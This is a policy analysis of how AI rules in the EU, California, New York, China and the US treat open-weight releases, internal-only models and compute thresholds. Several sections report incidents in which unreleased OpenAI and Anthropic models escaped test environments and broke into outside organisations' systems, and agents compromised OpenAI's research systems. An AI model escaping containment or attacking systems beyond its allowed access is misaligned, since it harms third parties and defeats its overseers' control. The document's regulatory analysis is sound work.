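Even a perfectly secure access tier can't keep a capability restricted once another developer publishes the weights of a similar model. If five developers can build such a model and each has an 80 percent chance of withholding the weights, the chance that all five withhold them is about 33 percent (0.8⁵), assuming they decide independently. Each additional developer that can build one lowers that chance further.

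National rules have the same weakness. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Chinese, so an American ban on publishing weights would not have changed the lag. If every Chinese developer had withheld its weights, Amazon's Ergo would probably have been the leader, and the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93. China moved toward restricting releases in October, when it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, along with restrictions on tools that find software flaws. Officials would have to decide whether publishing weights counts as an export.

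Zhang notes that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Commercial opposition would make such a procedure hard to introduce. In July 2026, after the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restrictions on open models. Within days, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it.

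## Systems used only inside the company

A developer can make money from a model that no customer uses by having it write software, design experiments or reduce the cost of running data centres. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, as they would if its weights were published or it were offered as a hosted service.

### Why a company might use a model instead of selling it

Selling a model also lets rivals use it, which matters much more if the model speeds up AI research than if it drafts letters. Suppose a company expects its next product to earn $2 billion a month until competitors match it, and an internal research model would bring the launch forward by two months. If the company keeps the model to itself, the head start is worth about $4 billion. If it sold rivals access for $1 billion, they would speed up too, and most of the head start would disappear.

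Internal use can also save money directly. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a programming agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that the agent made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models behind AlphaEvolve. Even a 1 percent saving on a computing bill of $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's current rate, is worth $400 million a year.

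Gains have the most room to compound in research, because a better research model can help produce a better successor. OpenAI's agents already complete many of the company's shorter research tasks.

A company that keeps a model in-house gives up sales, and the amount it could charge falls quickly as competitors catch up. So far, developers have mostly used their best models internally for a while and then sold them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. That lead is short, but it will represent more progress if internal models speed up research.

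A system used only inside the company gets none of the user complaints, independent testing, press coverage or scrutiny from competitors that a public release produces. Outsiders learn about it if the company chooses to tell them, an employee speaks out or something goes wrong.

### How internal use differs from external use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how internal and public models differ in how companies set them up, who can change them and what work they do. Developers add filters to public models and train them to refuse harmful requests, but for their own research they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. On the company's servers, an internal model may also be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do there.

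Customers use a model through an interface that limits and records what they do, but some employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. A careless or malicious employee could therefore cause harm with it. Companies also let one AI system assign work to others, and the group may behave in ways that the company did not see when it tested each system alone.

A company might give an internal model more sensitive work, such as studying detailed records of its users' behaviour, planning its business strategy or designing its next model. Elon Musk has written that Grok, xAI's model, would read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day, to choose what to show each user.

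When a company uses a system only internally, anonymous customers pose no danger, but a mistake or a disloyal employee could do more damage. A regulator therefore learns little about the internal version from tests of the public one, even when both use the same weights.

Regulators in some other industries act before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear inspectors work inside power stations, and that drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans and results before and during testing.

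### Which internal uses the law covers

Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026:

- the EU's AI Act, together with its code of practice for general-purpose models;
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which became law in September 2025;
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which became law that December;
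- the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments fixed at one moment, and regulators' lack of information.

The two state laws have the clearest scope. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so their public transparency reports apply only to released models. But large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". A company whose 50 best researchers rely on a model all day could argue that this is not extensive use, because its other 5,000 employees never use it.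 New York's law applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

AIREA would cover anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". These developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. But the bill would enforce this mainly by banning developers from deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The ban would not affect a company that kept its model in-house. In the EU, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal use.

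### Models that change between assessments

Product regulation is usually designed for a company that finishes a product, has it assessed and then sells it. An internal model may never go through these steps. Its developer can train it further on company data, connect it to new tools and make several specialised versions without announcing any of them. The company can go from experimenting with the model to relying on it daily with no clear moment of deployment.

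California and New York ask companies for a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. If a model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts to break into a test network at the time of one report and improved by two percentage points a week, it would succeed in 36 percent by the next report 13 weeks later, although no single week's change would look important. Companies must also disclose substantial modifications, but each company writes its own criteria for what is substantial.

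The EU's code of practice handles change better in principle, because it links new assessments to events, such as giving a model more tools or more computing power per answer, rather than to fixed dates. But a company has to update its report only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its earlier case for safety. The company could judge 20 small changes harmless one by one and never assess their combined effect. AIREA relies mainly on an assessment before release, with yearly updates to Congress on the evaluation programme, so changes in an internal model would go unnoticed longest under AIREA.

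### What regulators can find out

A regulator usually has to know that a law covers a company before it can demand the company's documents. Kwon and Casper argue that this requirement is circular for models used only internally, because those documents contain the facts that would show whether the law applies, such as a model's computing power and abilities. Under AIREA, officials could ask for a model's weights but might never learn that the model existed.

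The argument is strongest for a company that sells nothing, because regulators may not know it exists. They already know about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and can ask them for a list of their internal models where the law allows it. New York tries to identify lesser-known companies by requiring large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. California has no register, and New York's lists developers but not their internal models.

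The state laws also require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. New York's law has no equivalent protection. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and the quarterly summaries do not include the underlying test data. Neither state can independently check the reports or the summaries.

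In the EU, companies must give the Commission a detailed report on an advanced model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, the Commission would mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. If internal use itself counts as placing a model on the market, as some lawyers argue, the company would also have to submit the detailed report.

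Since January, the Commission has gained practical ways to investigate AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Commission's AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, could interview their employees during investigations and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act that month, put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose models, including supervision of users within the same corporate group. The amendment also provides for on-site inspections, which could let officials check what a company has told them.

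### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

Whether the AI Act covers AI used only inside a company depends partly on the difference between a model and a system. An AI system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do a job. The Act applies to systems that a company sells or "puts into service", which Article 3(11) defines to include supply "for own use in the Union". The Act therefore seems to cover an internal programming agent that an American developer gives to its engineers in Dublin.

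Pistillo finds support in other parts of Article 2. One applies the Act to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, and makes no exception for the company that developed it. Another applies when a system runs abroad but someone uses its output in the EU, so a developer that ran a research agent in California and sent the results to staff in Europe might still be covered. The July amendment also implies that a developer and a user can belong to the same group of companies, though lawmakers may have been thinking mainly of sister companies that build a model into products.

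The duties that matter most for frontier AI, such as assessing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to general-purpose models. Article 2 mentions these models only when a company places them "on the market", which in ordinary language excludes models the company keeps to itself. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

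Those who think the Act covers internal models rely on Recital 97, an explanatory passage in its preamble. Under it, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. A research agent needs access to code, computers and data, so a model that does useful internal work will nearly always be part of a system. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general ones.

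The best argument for the other side is in the same recital, which exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if this use does not affect anyone's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly applies the duties to internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer could argue that its research agent is useful but not essential, since people could do the same work more slowly.

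That argument becomes less convincing as companies hand over more of their work to AI. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so it is hard to call the model inessential to the company's products. For agents that build commercial models, the case for coverage is therefore stronger than the case against, but it relies heavily on a recital, which can help courts interpret EU law but cannot override its articles.

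### How far the research exemptions reach

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that also writes marketing copy or ordinary software would not qualify. Under Recital 25, other AI systems remain subject to the Act when people use them for research. The recital also treats research aimed at a product separately from scientific research.

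The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes improving a factory's production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the causes, but not an agent that makes the company's training runs more efficient.

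The comparison's point about purpose is helpful, but its point about size is weak. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still plainly scientific, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research. A project's purpose can also be unclear, since a new training method that begins as basic research may end up in the next commercial model.

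Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or on the market. This lets a developer experiment on an unfinished model without first meeting all the Act's requirements. The exemption should end when the developer starts to rely on the model for real work, but the Act does not specify how to identify that moment. According to a document on IPEX, a site where EU parliaments share legislative papers, the Commission will give priority to guidance on both exemptions.

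### The Commission's planned investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

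The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some about the security and outside evaluation of models. It later sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

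Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

Officials have given different accounts of why the Act might apply. In September the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including tests like these, "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. In October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, an official gave a narrower account, in which the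 rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

The narrower theory fits the text of Article 2(8) better, but under it a company would have no duty to prevent an escape until the escape had happened. If internal use counts as market placement, the duty begins earlier, but the exemption for testing then covers much less than its wording suggests.

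The Commission may be able to get around this problem. The code of practice, which both companies have signed, requires them to manage the risks of a covered model throughout its life, including before release. If a company later sold the model that escaped, or a version of it, the Commission could examine how carefully the company had tested it. This would fit with Bloomberg's report that officials may treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could not use this approach for a model that the company never released.

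The cases may also leave open whether the Act covers everyday internal use. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, the activity that Article 2(8) most clearly protects. If the Commission establishes that the Act applied even to tests, it will be hard to argue that the Act doesn't apply to an agent doing daily research. But if the Commission loses, a court could still decide that everyday internal use is covered.

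A company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $40 billion, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. The technology lawyer Barry Scannell told MLex that fines are the strongest penalty available to the AI Office. The July amendment mentions decisions to withdraw or recall an AI system from the market, but such an order would achieve little against a model that was never for sale.

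### What companies disclose

Developers now reveal more about internal use than they used to, mainly in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Pistillo quotes several examples. Anthropic wrote that its staff had increasingly used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training, and had used versions of Opus 4.7 substantially before its release. OpenAI mentioned internal use of an almost finished version of GPT-5.5 in that model's card.

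OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also adopted safety policies that require them to test how well their models can do AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic said models with highly effective supporting software might not be far from that level. OpenAI has since published detailed figures on the research its agents do.

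These disclosures show outsiders that internal use is growing and roughly what it is for. They include much less about which employees can change a model's instructions, which safeguards the company has removed or what the model can reach on its network. Companies also publish system cards when they release a model, so the cards describe internal use that has already taken place. If a company kept a model permanently in-house, no release would prompt it to publish a system card.

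### What closer oversight would cost

How much regulation slows research depends largely on what a company must do before it changes a model. If researchers update an internal model every day and a regulator needs three days to approve each update, most of the work stops. If the company instead has to record its changes for inspectors to read later, researchers can keep working. Keeping records still takes time, and officials need enough technical knowledge to understand them.

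A broad definition of internal use would add to the burden by covering harmless experiments. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would exempt most small experiments, but a regulator would have trouble checking the company's description of what the model does. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, though it could cover a large, harmless project and miss a small, dangerous one.

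Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Training methods and test results can reveal years of expensive work, and a government office could leak them, lose them to hackers or have to release them under a public records law. AIREA's power to demand weights carries the greatest risk, because anyone who stole the government's copy could run the model. Quarterly summaries are much safer to share, but a regulator largely has to trust that they are accurate.

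Inspectors can reduce the risk of leaks by examining sensitive material on the company's premises and taking away only their findings. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercial secrets under confidentiality rules. To judge whether an internal model is dangerous, an inspector would mainly need its test results, its permissions and a record of incidents, and would seldom need details of how it was trained.

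Weak oversight can also slow research. OpenAI paused some of its training after agents compromised its research systems. Companies still have an incentive to accept that risk, because strong security takes time and money and a rival may be moving faster. Kwon and Casper note that the best internal models are also attractive targets for foreign spies. A rule that applied to every leading developer would make being careful less of a competitive disadvantage, but a developer outside the regulator's reach could still move faster.

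## Which events bring a model under the law

An AI rule may start to apply when a developer sells a model, offers it as a free download, launches a public service or carries out a training run above a certain size. Some laws cover only companies with revenue above a set level. The route to market therefore determines which duties a developer has, and developers that know the rules can choose their route accordingly.

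### From specific uses to general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by the purpose their developers intended, and that purpose determined the developers' duties. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed heavy duties for "high-risk" ones, such as selecting job applicants or assessing borrowers. Developers of most other software had few or no new duties.

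A model that can write a poem, screen a job applicant and summarise a medical record has no single intended purpose. Under the draft, a company that built hiring software on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk rules, even if it could not inspect the training data or change the weights. The model's developer could have avoided those rules by not intending any high-risk use.

Governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT existed. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the law unless someone gave them a high-risk purpose. France took the chair in 2022 and proposed including them. According to European Sources Online, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have applied some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems and left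 the details to the Commission.

The European Parliament had more time to react to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 gave developers of "foundation models" duties of their own, such as assessing risks and summarising the copyrighted material they trained on. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise of 9 December 2023 set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025.

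The EU's slow procedure helped here, although slowness is usually a weakness in technology law. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft within a year, the new law would have had no rules for the most important AI models, and the EU would have had to start amending it immediately.

The older, use-based rules are still in the Act, but companies do not have to follow most of them yet. The July 2026 amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), so these rules will be the last part of the Act to take effect.

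### Placing a model on the market

The model rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is headquartered. The July amendment kept this wording, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing.

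ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* lists APIs, software libraries, downloads and physical copies among the ways to place a model on the market, so hosted access and open-weight release both count as doing so.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until its retirement. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil, compress and merge models, so it is hard to tell where one ends and another begins. A developer that opens hosted access in March and publishes the weights in June therefore has one model with one set of duties. It should still reassess the risks before publishing, because the guidelines call for more thorough checks before key decisions.

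The release date also affects when a company's duties begin. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. In December 2026, a company may therefore have full duties for a model it released in September 2025 but none yet for one it released in July 2025.

### Computing thresholds

The EU's AI Act uses the amount of computing power used to train a model to decide how strict its developer's duties are. A model that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The European Commission describes this amount as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm. The developer of such a model must evaluate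 it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

A common rule of thumb is that training computation is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³), just over the higher threshold.

Developers can do this calculation in advance, so the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends. A company must notify within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Of the EU triggers, this one depends least on the route to market, although lawyers still argue about how far the other duties apply before release.

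The company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its size. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. The duties still apply while officials consider the company's argument.

Computing power is easy to measure but becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. Bengio and colleagues cite a two- to sixfold yearly fall in the computing needed. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²³, well under the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually or change the threshold, but it first has to notice the problem.

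### The open-source exemption

Developers of open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Exempting them from documentation makes sense because anyone can examine a published model directly, but the weights do not show what the model was trained on.

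To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and must not make money from access. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer does not qualify if its licence is free for hobbyists but requires businesses to pay, or if it asks downloaders for personal data, unless it uses the data strictly for security. Alibaba's limits on commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model would probably disqualify that version.

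Models with systemic risk never qualify for the exemption, so it does little for developers of the strongest open models. These developers have the same duties as a company that rents out a model of the same size, including tracking serious incidents. They can meet their duties before release about as well as that company can, but afterwards they cannot see what most users do and depend on reports from other people.

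### Customers who modify a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not take on the duties of a model developer. It does so only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even then, it has to document only its changes. However, a company that makes changes on this scale to a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

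If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a customer could use up to 10²⁶ operations to modify it and stay within the guidelines' limit. But customers often cannot find out the original figure, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the details needed to calculate it. The guidelines then set the limit at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 30 times lower.

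The one-third rule exempts thousands of small companies, which is reasonable for most of them. But it is a poor test of danger, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less computing power than the limit.

Customers can still have duties because of what they build. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* points out that the Act can apply both to the developer of a model and to the company that sells a system containing it. A company that turns a general model into software for marking exams will have to meet the high-risk rules for education once they take effect, however little it changed the model.

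### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which has enforced the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August, can demand documents and, if these are inadequate, evaluate the model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce the risks or, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the power to evaluate covers models before release, though some lawyers dispute this reading.

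The Act's maximum fine also applies to companies that ignore a request for information or give misleading answers. Mondaq adds that businesses that build on a model can file complaints about its developer with the AI Office. These complaints give officials information independent of the developer, but only for models that have customers.

In addition to asking about security and outside evaluation, the AI Office wrote in August to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily supplied documents before the AI Office formally questioned them about their agents' break-ins, but it found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

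Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Soares also quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who considers market restrictions one of the Act's strongest tools but notes that a company could say it had shut down the faulty model and moved on to another. Because new models arrive every few months, an order against one may be out of date before a court rules on it.

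The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, while Anthropic alone has about 5,300. The legal power to evaluate a model is also of little use if another government can block access to it, and the EU took months to get Anthropic's Mythos for testing after the United States imposed export controls.

Ordering an open-weight developer to withdraw a model also achieves much less than ordering a host to do so, because the developer can take down only its own download page.

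### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would trigger the EU's strictest duties but none under either state law. Both states also reserve their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York added this revenue test when it amended its law in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

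A revenue test spares start-ups, but it measures a company's size rather than the danger of its model. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could train a model far above the computing threshold and still avoid most of the duties.

California's SB 53 requires the same transparency report whether a developer offers hosted access to a model or publishes its weights. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The EU's maximum fine is 3 percent of sales. For a company with $40 billion in sales, that is $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation.

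Whether China's rules apply depends on who the service is for. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for the content, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The final version exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public.

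This design reflects concern about what citizens read, so it places more duties on the provider of a harmless public chatbot than on a company that uses a powerful model for its own research. It also leaves developers fairly free to publish weights, since uploading a file is not obviously a service to the public.

### The same model under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It might rent the model out or publish the weights. A customer with $50 million in revenue might then fine-tune it using 10²⁴ operations and offer the public a tutoring service that marks exams. In the table, each release is assumed to reach users in the place concerned.

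| Law | Hosted access | Open weights | Modified by the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All model duties, including those for systemic risk | The same duties, with no open-source exemption | Developer keeps its duties. Customer has no model duties but will have high-risk duties for marking exams |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency report and incident reports | The same duties | Developer keeps its duties. Customer's status is unclear, but its revenue is too low for the main ones |
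| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California, plus registration | The same duties | Similar to California |
| China's interim measures | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence public opinion | Probably none for publishing alone. Whoever offers the public a service has the duties | Customer has the duties as the provider of the public service |

The customer's status in California is unclear because the law adds the computing power of the original training run to that of later changes. A literal reading could make anyone who fine-tunes a model of this size a "frontier developer". Lawmakers probably did not intend that, since the customer did less than 1 percent of the training.

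In the EU and the two states, a developer gains almost no legal advantage from choosing between hosted access and open weights. A regulator could reasonably object that the law treats the two alike even though only hosted access can be withdrawn after release. In China the choice matters a great deal, because publishing the weights moves most of the duties to other companies.

### How rules change the choice of route

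When a law applies only on release, a developer can delay release, leave out a region or keep the model for itself. In September 2024 Meta published versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, under a licence that gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use them. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulation, and its dispute with regulators at the time was mostly about data protection. The case shows that a company will withhold a model from one market, but not how often rules lead companies to do so.

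Evidence with larger numbers comes from other industries. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines what happened when American plastics suppliers suddenly faced lawsuits over medical implants. Vitek, a small company, had made jaw implants using Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, and when Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, patients sued DuPont. Each implant contained only a few cents' worth of Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

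Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36 percent relative to the others, while patents for the plastics used in implants did not fall significantly. The threat of lawsuits against suppliers had mostly hurt innovation by their customers. In 1998 Congress protected the suppliers from most such claims.

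A developer of open-weight models is in much the same position as DuPont. It earns little or nothing from each use, cannot control what people build and may have more money than the company that caused the harm. Strict liability for everything downloaders do would probably lead some developers to stop publishing weights. Hosts have less reason to withdraw, because they can charge for the risk and block dangerous uses, and because they get most of their income from customers, whereas DuPont could give up implants with little effect on its business.

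The direction of the effect therefore applies best to open weights, but the 36 percent figure does not carry over. Patents also measure invention rather than welfare, and some of the implants that were never developed might have injured people, as Vitek's did.

The EU has shelved its plans for AI liability rules, but its new Product Liability Directive covers software and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never placed the product on the market. Soares quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want a model to escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent that.

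The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers evidence on small companies. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that consumers lose about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

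The study relies heavily on changes over time in one store, so Google's changes to the store might explain some of the exits. Apps are also cheap to make, and many of those that left may have earned too little to justify a day of legal work. A frontier developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will not abandon Europe to avoid writing documentation. Small companies that adapt models are a better comparison, and the EU's one-third rule protects most of them from developers' duties. The high-risk rules could still drive some of these companies away when the rules take effect.

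### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Rules can also change how much work each company in a supply chain does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first sets a safety level, *b*. The specialist then sets the final level, *s*, by raising *b* or leaving it unchanged. The two companies share revenue, which rises with safety.

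In the simplest example, revenue equals total safety, *s*, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer adds *b* and the specialist adds the remaining *s* − *b*. If they split the revenue equally, the developer earns *s*/2 − *b*² and the specialist earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *b*)².

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level (*b*) | Final level (*s*) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
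|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop working on safety, because the specialist will have to do all the work. The specialist still makes a tiny profit, so it complies, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 would lower it by almost a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 cannot reduce safety in this way.

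With strong rules for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise alone could not achieve this, because if the developer raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1, leaving the developer worse off than with no agreement. The law makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist will backfire under any revenue split that gives each company a share. They also simulate a developer and three specialists that choose both safety and performance. A rule for specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three fields, while a rule for the developer alone raised it slightly in all three.

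The EU's 2021 draft put most duties on whoever sold a system for a particular use, which is close to the arrangement that backfires. The final Act also gives duties to developers of the underlying models, which is an improvement according to this analysis. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, the developer has most of the duties for now and the specialist has few.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that safer products always earn more. A hospital will pay extra for software that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers will pay extra for an AI system that refuses to help attack a stranger's network. Both companies may do little about that kind of danger without a rule, so a weak rule would displace little voluntary work. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can add, but a specialist's filter may be a poor substitute for careful training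 by the developer.

The problem of broken promises also depends on the route to market. A developer that hosts its model can write safety requirements into its contracts and close the accounts of specialists who ignore them, so the contracts can partly do what the law does in the example. A developer that publishes the weights can put the same requirements in its licence, but to enforce them it would have to find the people who break them and take them to court.

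## The United States in 2026: release rules made in response to new models

The United States has no federal law on when a company may release a frontier model. When Anthropic and OpenAI built models that were unusually good at exploiting software flaws, the Trump administration responded with an executive order, export controls, private requests and voluntary agreements. It worked out most of the details after seeing the models, and kept some details secret.

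### The order of 2 June

Trump was ready to sign an order on advanced AI in late May but postponed it at short notice. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the version he signed on 2 June was nearly identical.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to prepare a classified test of how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". As part of the test, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as covered. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

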